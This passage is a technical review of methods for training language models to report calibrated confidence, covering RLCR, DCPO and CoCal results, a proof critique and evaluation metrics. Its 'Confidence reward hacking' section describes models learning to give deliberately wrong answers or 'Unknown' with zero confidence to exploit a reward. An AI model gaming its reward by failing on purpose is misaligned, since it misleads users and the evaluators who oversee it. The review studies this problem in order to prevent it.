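Damani and colleagues trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, and removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The table shows results on 1,000 test questions with both paragraphs present, and averages over the six other datasets, which cover trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. The separate classifiers are models of the same size, trained to predict from the question and the full response whether the RLVR model was right.

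| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets: accuracy (%) | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training, stated | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR, stated | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLVR, probe | 63.0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
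| RLVR, classifier (log loss) | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, classifier (Brier score) | 63.0 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 53.9 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 is what a model would get if it always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time. RLCR removed nearly all of that calibration error and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Its accuracy was 0.9 points lower, a difference well within chance. If one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of 1,000 questions, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

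On HotpotQA, the separate classifiers did almost as well as RLCR. The gap was larger on unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's AUROC was 0.68 and theirs was at most 0.60. But RLCR's ECE on those questions was still high, at 0.21. Answer probability had the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, so a post-hoc correction might have made it a strong alternative to RLCR with almost no extra computation.

RLCR differs from RLVR in both its reward and its prompt, which requires the model to discuss its uncertainty before giving a numerical confidence. Damani and colleagues tested the two changes separately. Asking the RLVR model for the same analysis lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Omitting the analysis from the RLCR model's response raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened the response by more than half. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from the reward.

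The results on mathematics were less favourable to RLCR. After training on 15,000 problems, it matched RLVR's accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%) and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifiers reached the same ECE but had a much better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). The model's analyses of its mathematical work were often generic, so the researchers added a supervised warm-up, training the model to imitate 500 analyses by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, before applying RLCR. This raised AUROC to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on non-mathematical questions to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for RLVR.

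Most of the accuracy loss came from a formatting habit the model picked up in the mathematics training. The researchers first suspected that the warm-up had caused forgetting, but when they read the model's responses, they found that it often worked out the correct answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to put arbitrary numbers there brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

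RLCR was also nearly as accurate as RLVR when Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA experiment with two other models. OLMo-2-7B scored 61.3% with RLCR and 61.7% with RLVR, while Qwen3-8B scored 61.8% and 62.7%. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but RLCR was slightly behind in all four comparisons on the kind of question used for training. Its effect on calibration varied, and Qwen3-8B's ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

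### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration pull a model in opposing directions while it is overconfident. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient of an objective is the direction of change that improves it fastest. Their proposition concerns a model's possible responses to one question, each with a correctness *c* and a confidence *q*. It states that the inner product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient is

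−(slope of the calibration loss) × covariance(*c*, *q*)

A negative inner product means a small step along either gradient makes the other objective worse. The result mainly assumes that the model's average confidence is above its accuracy, which makes the slope positive, and that its more confident responses are right more often, which makes the covariance positive. One way to lower average confidence is then to produce fewer of these confident, more accurate responses.

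The proof has a gap. Ma and colleagues define the calibration loss by comparing average confidence with accuracy, but when they take its gradient they let only confidence vary and hold accuracy fixed. A change that makes right answers more common also reduces overconfidence, and the missing term represents that benefit. For a squared loss, restoring it gives

2 × overconfidence × variance(*c*) × (1 − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀)

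where *μ*₁ is the average confidence of right responses and *μ*₀ that of wrong ones. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The result cannot be negative, because *μ*₁ − *μ*₀ is at most 1. The proposition therefore applies only to training that treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence to match. Even then, it compares only the two steepest directions. A model could still become better calibrated by stating a lower number after the same reasoning, at no cost to its answers.

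### How both results can hold

Accuracy and calibration can still conflict during training under RLCR's reward. Suppose a model has two approaches to a problem and uses each half the time. The first is right 50% of the time, and the model states 100% confidence after using it. The second is right 40% of the time, and the model states 60%. For accuracy *p* and stated confidence *q*, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², which is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the first approach and 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 for the second. RLCR will therefore make the second approach more common at first, and accuracy will fall from 45% towards 40%.

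This is consistent with Damani and colleagues' theorem, which describes the best policy for a model that can choose any answer and any confidence. That policy is still to use the first approach and state 50%, which earns 0.25. Ma and colleagues' argument is about training towards that policy, when the same parameters have to produce both the reasoning and a confidence that is still wrong. A model that learns to state 50% soon enough will return to the first approach. If it has almost stopped using that approach by then, it will have few chances to learn from it, and a training run of ordinary length may end with lower accuracy.

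*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar obstacle to training a model's stated confidence. A model learns only from the confidence numbers it generates, and Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model already states it. Before training, three models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, although low numbers would often have earned more reward. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise.

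*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and calibration can also support each other. Its method concentrates training on responses that the model ranks wrongly, such as right answers with low probability and wrong answers with high probability, because these are the most informative for both accuracy and discrimination.

### DCPO

Ma and colleagues' method, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), separately rewards the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for how close the stated number is to a target. In the example with two approaches, DCPO would reinforce the first for being right more often and separately teach the model to state a lower number after it. Both rewards update the same parameters, so some interference is still possible.

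DCPO's confidence target is the average of the attempt's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of right answers among the eight attempts at the same problem. If six of the eight are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. The group's accuracy varies less by chance than a single attempt's correctness does. The average is a compromise between the two targets that Finlay and colleagues used separately, for confidence before and after answering.

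DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the model's confidence and the target, which can reward exaggerated confidence. If the model can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones, it minimises the penalty in this example by reporting 0.875, the more common target, although only 75% of the attempts are right. The paper's theorem that separate training gives correct confidences assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it does not cover DCPO's penalty.

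The method worked well in the paper's experiments all the same. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stated | 46.4 | 0.435 |
| RLVR | Token probability | 60.4 | 0.248 |
| RLVR | Stated | 57.4 | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated | 56.5 | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8 | 0.128 |

DCPO matched ordinary training in accuracy. Its main advantage over RLCR was accuracy, which was 4.3 points higher, while its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.011 lower. The paper highlights a fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, but 0.435 is the untrained model's ECE, so part of the fall reflects higher accuracy.

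Having to state a confidence also lowered accuracy, as the two RLVR rows show. The same trained model was right 60.4% of the time when asked only for an answer, and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, which its training had not covered. RLCR trailed the lower figure by 0.9 points, the same gap as on HotpotQA. Its losses were also concentrated in small tests. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, RLCR scored 32.8%, against 40.0% for the RLVR model stating its confidence. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, RLCR was ahead by 2 points.

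The strongest support for separate rewards comes from removing them from DCPO, which lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. Using only the group's accuracy as the target kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised ECE to 0.209, while using only individual correctness gave 58.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.138. On three sets of programming problems, average accuracy was 48.2% for RLCR, 51.4% for RLVR and 51.5% for DCPO.

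### Later replications

Two studies from September 2026 repeated both methods on Qwen3-8B with the same training problems and reached opposite conclusions. The figures for Qwen3-14B are averages of the results that Ma and colleagues published for each test.

| Study | Model and test | RLVR accuracy (%) | RLCR accuracy (%) | DCPO accuracy (%) | RLCR ECE | DCPO ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 | – | 0.03 | – |
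| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 | – | 0.10 | – |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 64.3 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 0.140 | 0.135 |
| Ni and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 63.8 | 53.9 | 58.8 | 0.105 | 0.139 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 0.145 | 0.122 |

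Ni and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy with RLCR and a smaller one with DCPO, although DCPO is designed to avoid any. Wang and colleagues found no loss with either method. Both groups found that the two methods greatly reduce calibration error.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. Ni and colleagues used the same five test sets as Ma and colleagues, four of which have 45 problems or fewer. Wang and colleagues averaged over eight sets, including several larger ones, and took 32 samples for each AIME problem. The accuracy they report for their RLVR baseline may also be a little low. They report calibration for the baseline's stated confidence, so they probably measured its accuracy on responses that included a confidence number. Ni and colleagues found that including this number lowered an RLVR model's accuracy from 63.8% to 60.2%.

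Results also depend on when training stops. In Ni and colleagues' run, DCPO's accuracy fell from 62.2% after 80 steps to 58.8% after 120, while its ECE improved from 0.220 to 0.139. This is consistent with a trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but a 3.4-point change within one run is also a reason not to draw conclusions from a single checkpoint.

Results on other models are also mixed. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) reports that RLCR could not match RLVR's accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B. Puri and colleagues, whose team overlaps with RLCR's creators, compared the two methods on three tasks with Qwen3-8B. RLCR was ahead on medical diagnosis (55% against 50%) and slightly behind on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs (17% against 19%) and on programming (27% against 29%).

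### Two ways to reduce the cost

Wang and colleagues propose a different kind of supervised warm-up. They sample 50 responses per question and give each a target confidence equal to the average of its correctness and the question's success rate. They select equal numbers of responses for every target value, so the model trains on low confidences as often as high ones. The model learns confidence from all these responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. After this warm-up, RLCR's accuracy on mathematics rose from 65.3% to 67.2%, and its ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086. Accuracy on other subjects rose by almost two points, which did not happen after Damani and colleagues' warm-up.

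Ni and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating confidence with a small separate network. Their method, CoCal, trains this network to predict correctness from the model's activations, using the attempts that RLVR already produces. The model's accuracy stays at 63.8% because its own training doesn't change. On mathematics, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096 and an AUROC of 0.896, both better than RLCR's and DCPO's.

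On factual questions, a version of CoCal had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR. This seems to conflict with Damani and colleagues' finding that separate classifiers transfer poorly. One difference is that CoCal learns from every stage of training, including the many errors the model makes early on. The same network trained only on the finished model's responses had an ECE of 0.176 on these questions, still well below RLCR's. But CoCal needs access to the model's activations, and it does not improve the confidence that the model itself states to users.

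### Testing larger models

The largest model in these comparisons has 14 billion parameters. In Ma and colleagues' results, RLCR trailed RLVR by 3.9 points at 8 billion parameters and 4.5 at 14 billion, so the gap shows no sign yet of shrinking with size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither the theorem nor the proposition predicts one.

A better test would compare RLVR, RLCR, DCPO and a separate predictor across several sizes of one model family, up to hundreds of billions of parameters. All versions would need the same data, length limits and evaluation prompts, and several training runs each. The test sets would have to be much larger than AIME. If two models disagree on 20% of questions, it takes about 8,000 questions to make a one-point difference in accuracy twice its standard error.

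Longer runs would help identify the cause. If RLCR loses accuracy only before it reaches the optimum, its accuracy gap with RLVR should close as training continues, and a warm-up that spreads out the confidence numbers should close it sooner. If the gap persisted in long runs but shrank in larger models, that would suggest competition for limited parameters.

Researchers could also measure the conflict directly by computing the gradients of the accuracy and calibration rewards on the same batch of responses and checking whether they oppose each other. Ma and colleagues found that the size of the gradients was steadier during training under DCPO than under RLCR, but gradient size doesn't show whether the two rewards conflict. Repeating the measurement at different training stages and model sizes would show whether the conflict weakens as overconfidence falls and whether it is weaker in larger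 models.

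## How optimising a confidence score can mislead

A measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in a 1975 article on British monetary policy. It affects confidence scores in two ways. A score may reward the wrong behaviour: expected calibration error (ECE) rewards a constant forecast, and plain accuracy rewards guessing. Or a score may reward the right behaviour while the model learns a substitute that works only on questions like those in its training. A better formula can prevent the first problem, but only tests on questions unlike those in training can reveal the second.

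### Confidence reward hacking

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, use the term "confidence reward hacking" for a model that answers wrongly or abstains on purpose, with low confidence, because the reward scheme pays more for it. A small change to the RLCR reward is enough to make this worthwhile. RLCR pays correctness minus the squared error of the confidence. A developer who wants better calibration might give the squared error a weight *k*:

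reward = *c* − *k*(*q* − *c*)²

As before, *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model does best to state *q* = *p*, and its expected reward is then

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. At a weight of *k* = 1, an honest attempt has an expected score of *p*², which is never lower than 0. At *k* = 2, the expected score is *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect −0.12 from an honest attempt, so it would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In general, for any *k* above 1, the deliberately wrong answer has the higher expected score when *p* is below 1 − 1/*k*.

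Rewarding confidence alone is worse. Without the correctness term, a model can earn the highest possible reward, 0, on any question by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it.

The logarithmic score has the same problem at every weight *k*. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, the best expected reward is *p* − *kH*(*p*), where *H*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) is the expected log penalty. At *k* = 1, this is negative for *p* below about 0.65. A smaller weight lowers that limit but never to zero, because *H*(*p*) shrinks more slowly than *p* as *p* approaches 0. Combining a small enough weight with a minimum confidence fixes this. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a right answer at that confidence earns 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so the model gains nothing by failing.

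### Conditions for a non-hackable reward

Let *f*(*q*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *q*, and *g*(*q*) the reward for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- *f* rises with confidence and *g* falls.
- The model gets the highest expected reward by stating its true probability of being right.
- That highest expected reward rises with the probability of being right.

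The first condition follows from the second, which is the definition of a proper scoring rule. The third depends on the slope of the best expected reward, *pf*(*p*) + (1 − *p*)*g*(*p*). Since *p* is the best number to state, a tiny change in the stated number barely changes that reward, so the slope is *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*). As confidence increases, *f* never falls and *g* never rises, so the slope is smallest near 0. A proper scheme is therefore safe if, at almost no confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. At *k* = 2, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0, so the scheme fails. At *k* = 1, both earn 0 and it just passes.

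Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, regardless of the model's stated confidence. A model therefore gains nothing by failing on purpose, but it also has no incentive to report its chances of being correct honestly.

Non-hackable rewards turn out to be closely related to benchmarks that penalise errors. On such a benchmark with threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). Suppose a developer scores each response at every threshold from 0 to 1, and treats it as an answer where the stated confidence is above the threshold and as an abstention elsewhere. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on each threshold, the total rewards are

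right: ∫ *w*(*t*) d*t*

wrong: −∫ *w*(*t*) *t*/(1 − *t*) d*t*

with both integrals running from 0 to *q*. The weights *w*(*t*) = 2(1 − *t*) give 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Equal weights give *q* and *q* + ln(1 − *q*), which punish confident errors much more heavily. At 99% confidence, an error costs 0.98 under RLCR and 3.6 under equal weights.

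Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is an average of this kind, apart from fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers. The bonus for right answers must be at least as large as the bonus for wrong ones. Choosing such a reward therefore means deciding how much weight to give each abstention threshold.

### Experiments with a small model

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards and tested it with 16 answers per question. In one dataset, a modified HotpotQA, easy questions come with both paragraphs needed to answer them, medium questions with one, and hard questions with neither. BigMath and DeepMath are sets of mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

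| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Squared error only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and squared error, *k* = 1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |
| Correctness and squared error, *k* = 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Correctness and log penalty, *k* = 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
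| Correctness and log penalty, *k* = 0.19 | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 31.4 |

Doubling the weight on the squared error reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy HotpotQA questions and by more than half on hard ones. We would expect this if the model gives up on questions it is unlikely to get right. Some of the hacked models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

The models trained only on squared error had almost perfect calibration scores. On BigMath, one such model got 0.01% of its answers right, with an ECE of 0.005 and a Brier score of 0.0002. The RLCR model got 67% right, with an ECE of 0.024 and a Brier score of 0.153. A proper score penalises a forecaster for always giving the same probability only if the forecaster can't control the events. A model chooses its own answers, so it can get a near-perfect score by answering wrongly and reporting almost no confidence.

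The formula does not predict where hacking will appear. The model got only about a third of the hard BigMath problems right, so at *k* = 2 it should have given up on many of them, but its accuracy hardly changed. On DeepMath, its accuracy fell to zero even on the easy problems. Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking occurs to future work.

Partial hacking may also be harder to notice than total collapse. If a model gets better at easy questions during training but gives up on hard ones, its overall accuracy can still rise, and a developer who tracks only that will miss the problem.

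Removing the incentive to fail does not guarantee that training will go well. Most of the non-hackable rewards gave about the same accuracy as rewarding correctness alone, but the reward with equal weights on all thresholds reached only 33% on DeepMath's easy problems, compared with 53% for correctness alone.

Results for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B largely agreed with the theory, but the researchers tested these two models on fewer datasets. All three models are small and answered with extended reasoning switched off. A larger model that gets most training questions right would gain less from giving up at *k* = 2, but it might also find the loophole sooner. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

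Some developers may even want this behaviour. At *k* = 2, a model maximises its reward by giving up when its chance of being right is below 50%, which is also the threshold on a benchmark that deducts one point per error. When both relevant paragraphs are missing, "Unknown" may well be the most helpful response. But the reward is the same for "Unknown" as for an invented answer with a confidence of 0, and a user who sees only the answer could be badly misled by the invented one.

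### Rewards that lean towards over- or underconfidence

Rewards that favour honest confidence can still differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right. Under RLCR, stating 90% or 70% lowers the expected reward by the same 0.01. Under the reward with equal weights, stating 90% lowers it by 0.039 and stating 70% by 0.019, so a model that is unsure of its exact chances does better to err on the low side.

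Tan and colleagues construct two families of non-hackable rewards and place them on a spectrum, one on each side of RLCR. Rewarding correctness alone is at the overconfident end, and the equal-weights reward is at the other. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy on BigMath, in percentage points. A larger number in a reward's name means that it leans further toward its end of the spectrum.

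| Reward | Overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 31.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 3.8 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 1.5 |
| RLCR | 2.4 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 1.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | −4.2 |
| Equal weights | 0.5 |

The overall trend matches the theory, but after the first few rows the results follow the predicted order only loosely. Every reward in the table except correctness alone is maximised only by reporting honest confidence, so perfect training would have brought all their values to zero. The differences show how a reward's shape matters when training is imperfect. A developer might, for example, choose a reward that leans towards underconfidence when confident errors are dangerous.

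### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied what ten open models learn from a sound training target. The questions were multiple-choice and covered academic subjects (from MMLU-Pro), medicine and arithmetic. Each model first answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The researchers then trained a copy of the model, with a probe on its activations, to predict from a question the probability that the original model would assign to the correct option. The copy lost the ability to answer questions, so it could not game its score by answering wrongly.

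The researchers used test questions from topics they had left out of training. On these, the correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the numbers that untrained models stated. The two figures differ in both training and the source of the confidence score, since the first uses a probe and the second uses the model's written text.

A high correlation with accuracy does not prove that the models had learned to recognise their errors. Yax and colleagues also compared confidence with consistency, which measures how concentrated the original model's probabilities are. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on four-option questions from left-out topics:

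| Subject | Confidence and accuracy | Confidence and consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

In medicine, the model's confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy, although it was trained to predict accuracy. Most of the other models did the same on medical and academic questions.

Arithmetic was probably different because its test questions were so similar to the training questions. The left-out category was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data included one-digit addition and multiplication by longer numbers. The training data had nothing as similar to the left-out medical topics, such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy in medicine or academic subjects, their confidence also followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence moved away from accuracy and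 towards consistency as questions became less similar to the training data (a correlation of 0.49).

The order of learning fits this account. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training. On the academic and medical questions, longer training made confidence match accuracy almost perfectly, but only for the training questions.

Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can detect how concentrated its own answer is on any question. But like an outside observer, it needs examples of its performance on a topic to learn that it is usually wrong there.

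A simpler explanation would be that the probe, which sat at the end of the network, was just reading the answer probabilities the network was about to produce. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a probe halfway through the network. Confidence still followed consistency, but the closer match with accuracy in arithmetic mostly disappeared.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion for stated confidence. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B brought its stated confidence closer to its uncertainty about the answer in a separate run, even when the training labels recorded only whether to answer or delegate the question.

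### Why repeated errors escape

A model can score as high on consistency for a firm false belief as for a firm true one. Suppose a model gives 97% of its probability to the right option on one question and 97% to a wrong option on another. In both cases, each of the other three options gets 1%. Its accuracy is 0.97 on the first question and 0.01 on the second, but its consistency is 0.88 on both. In the medical test, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was far too high on many questions where its accuracy was close to zero, because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

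How much this matters depends on how common such errors are in a subject. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions consistently in each of two subjects. In the familiar subject, 70 of the 80 consistent answers are right, as are 10 of the other 20. A developer fits the confidence score to these results, setting it to 0.875 for consistent answers and 0.5 for the rest, which gives an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.69. In the unfamiliar subject, the model has learned more false information, and only 40 of the 80 consistent answers are right, along with 10 of the other 20. The same confidence scores give an ECE of 0.30 and an AUROC of 0.50 in this subject.

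Real models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions, then generated three more answers to each question. All three matched the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

But in the same experiment, the models' stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. Stated confidence may therefore contain information that agreement lacks. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the models made so few errors and the experiment used only three extra samples per question.

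Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect its consistent errors from its internal signals alone, because its training text contains falsehoods, and true and false beliefs can produce the same signal. Their experiments support this only for small, compressed models that judge a question before answering it, without writing out their reasoning. A model that works through a problem may find evidence against its first belief. A search result or an answer from a model that made different mistakes can also help.

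### Which figures to read together

One option is to report a single number that resists hacking, such as the average RLCR reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score. On BigMath, it was 0.52 for the RLCR model, 0.36 for the model trained on correctness alone, and 0 for the models that had learned to fail. But a good training reward can be a poor way to report results, because a model with high accuracy can still score well when its confidence estimates are poor. The invented model C scores 0.80 − 0.1825 = 0.62, higher than A's 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, although C's confidence is the same for every answer.

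Separate figures are needed because each can expose a failure that the others miss.

| Figure | Failure it exposes | Why other figures can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, by difficulty | Deliberate errors with low confidence | ECE and the Brier score are almost perfect |
| ECE or another calibration measure | Confidence that is too high or too low | Accuracy and AUROC ignore the level of the numbers |
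| AUROC | The same confidence for every answer | Accuracy and ECE can equal those of an informative model |
| Abstention rate | Declining hard questions, or never declining | Accuracy counts an abstention as an error |
| All of these on unseen domains | Confidence that depends on familiar topics | Every figure can look good on familiar questions |

The abstention rate matters most when an evaluator computes calibration only from the questions a model answers. If A declined its 50 low-confidence questions, its remaining answers would be 90% right and still perfectly calibrated. Only the abstention rate would show directly that A had skipped half the questions.

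Leaving a topic out of training is not enough to test a confidence score on an unseen domain if the topic's questions closely resemble those that remain, as the arithmetic results show. An evaluator should also look for subjects in which the model holds false beliefs. One way is to ask every question ten times and keep those on which all ten answers agree. Consistency is then equal across the remaining questions, so if confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones, it must depend on something else. An AUROC near 0.5 would suggest that the confidence score measures only consistency.

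An unseen domain also loses its value as a test once developers use its results to choose between versions of a model. They are then optimising for that domain too, and need a new one to find out whether the model's confidence transfers.
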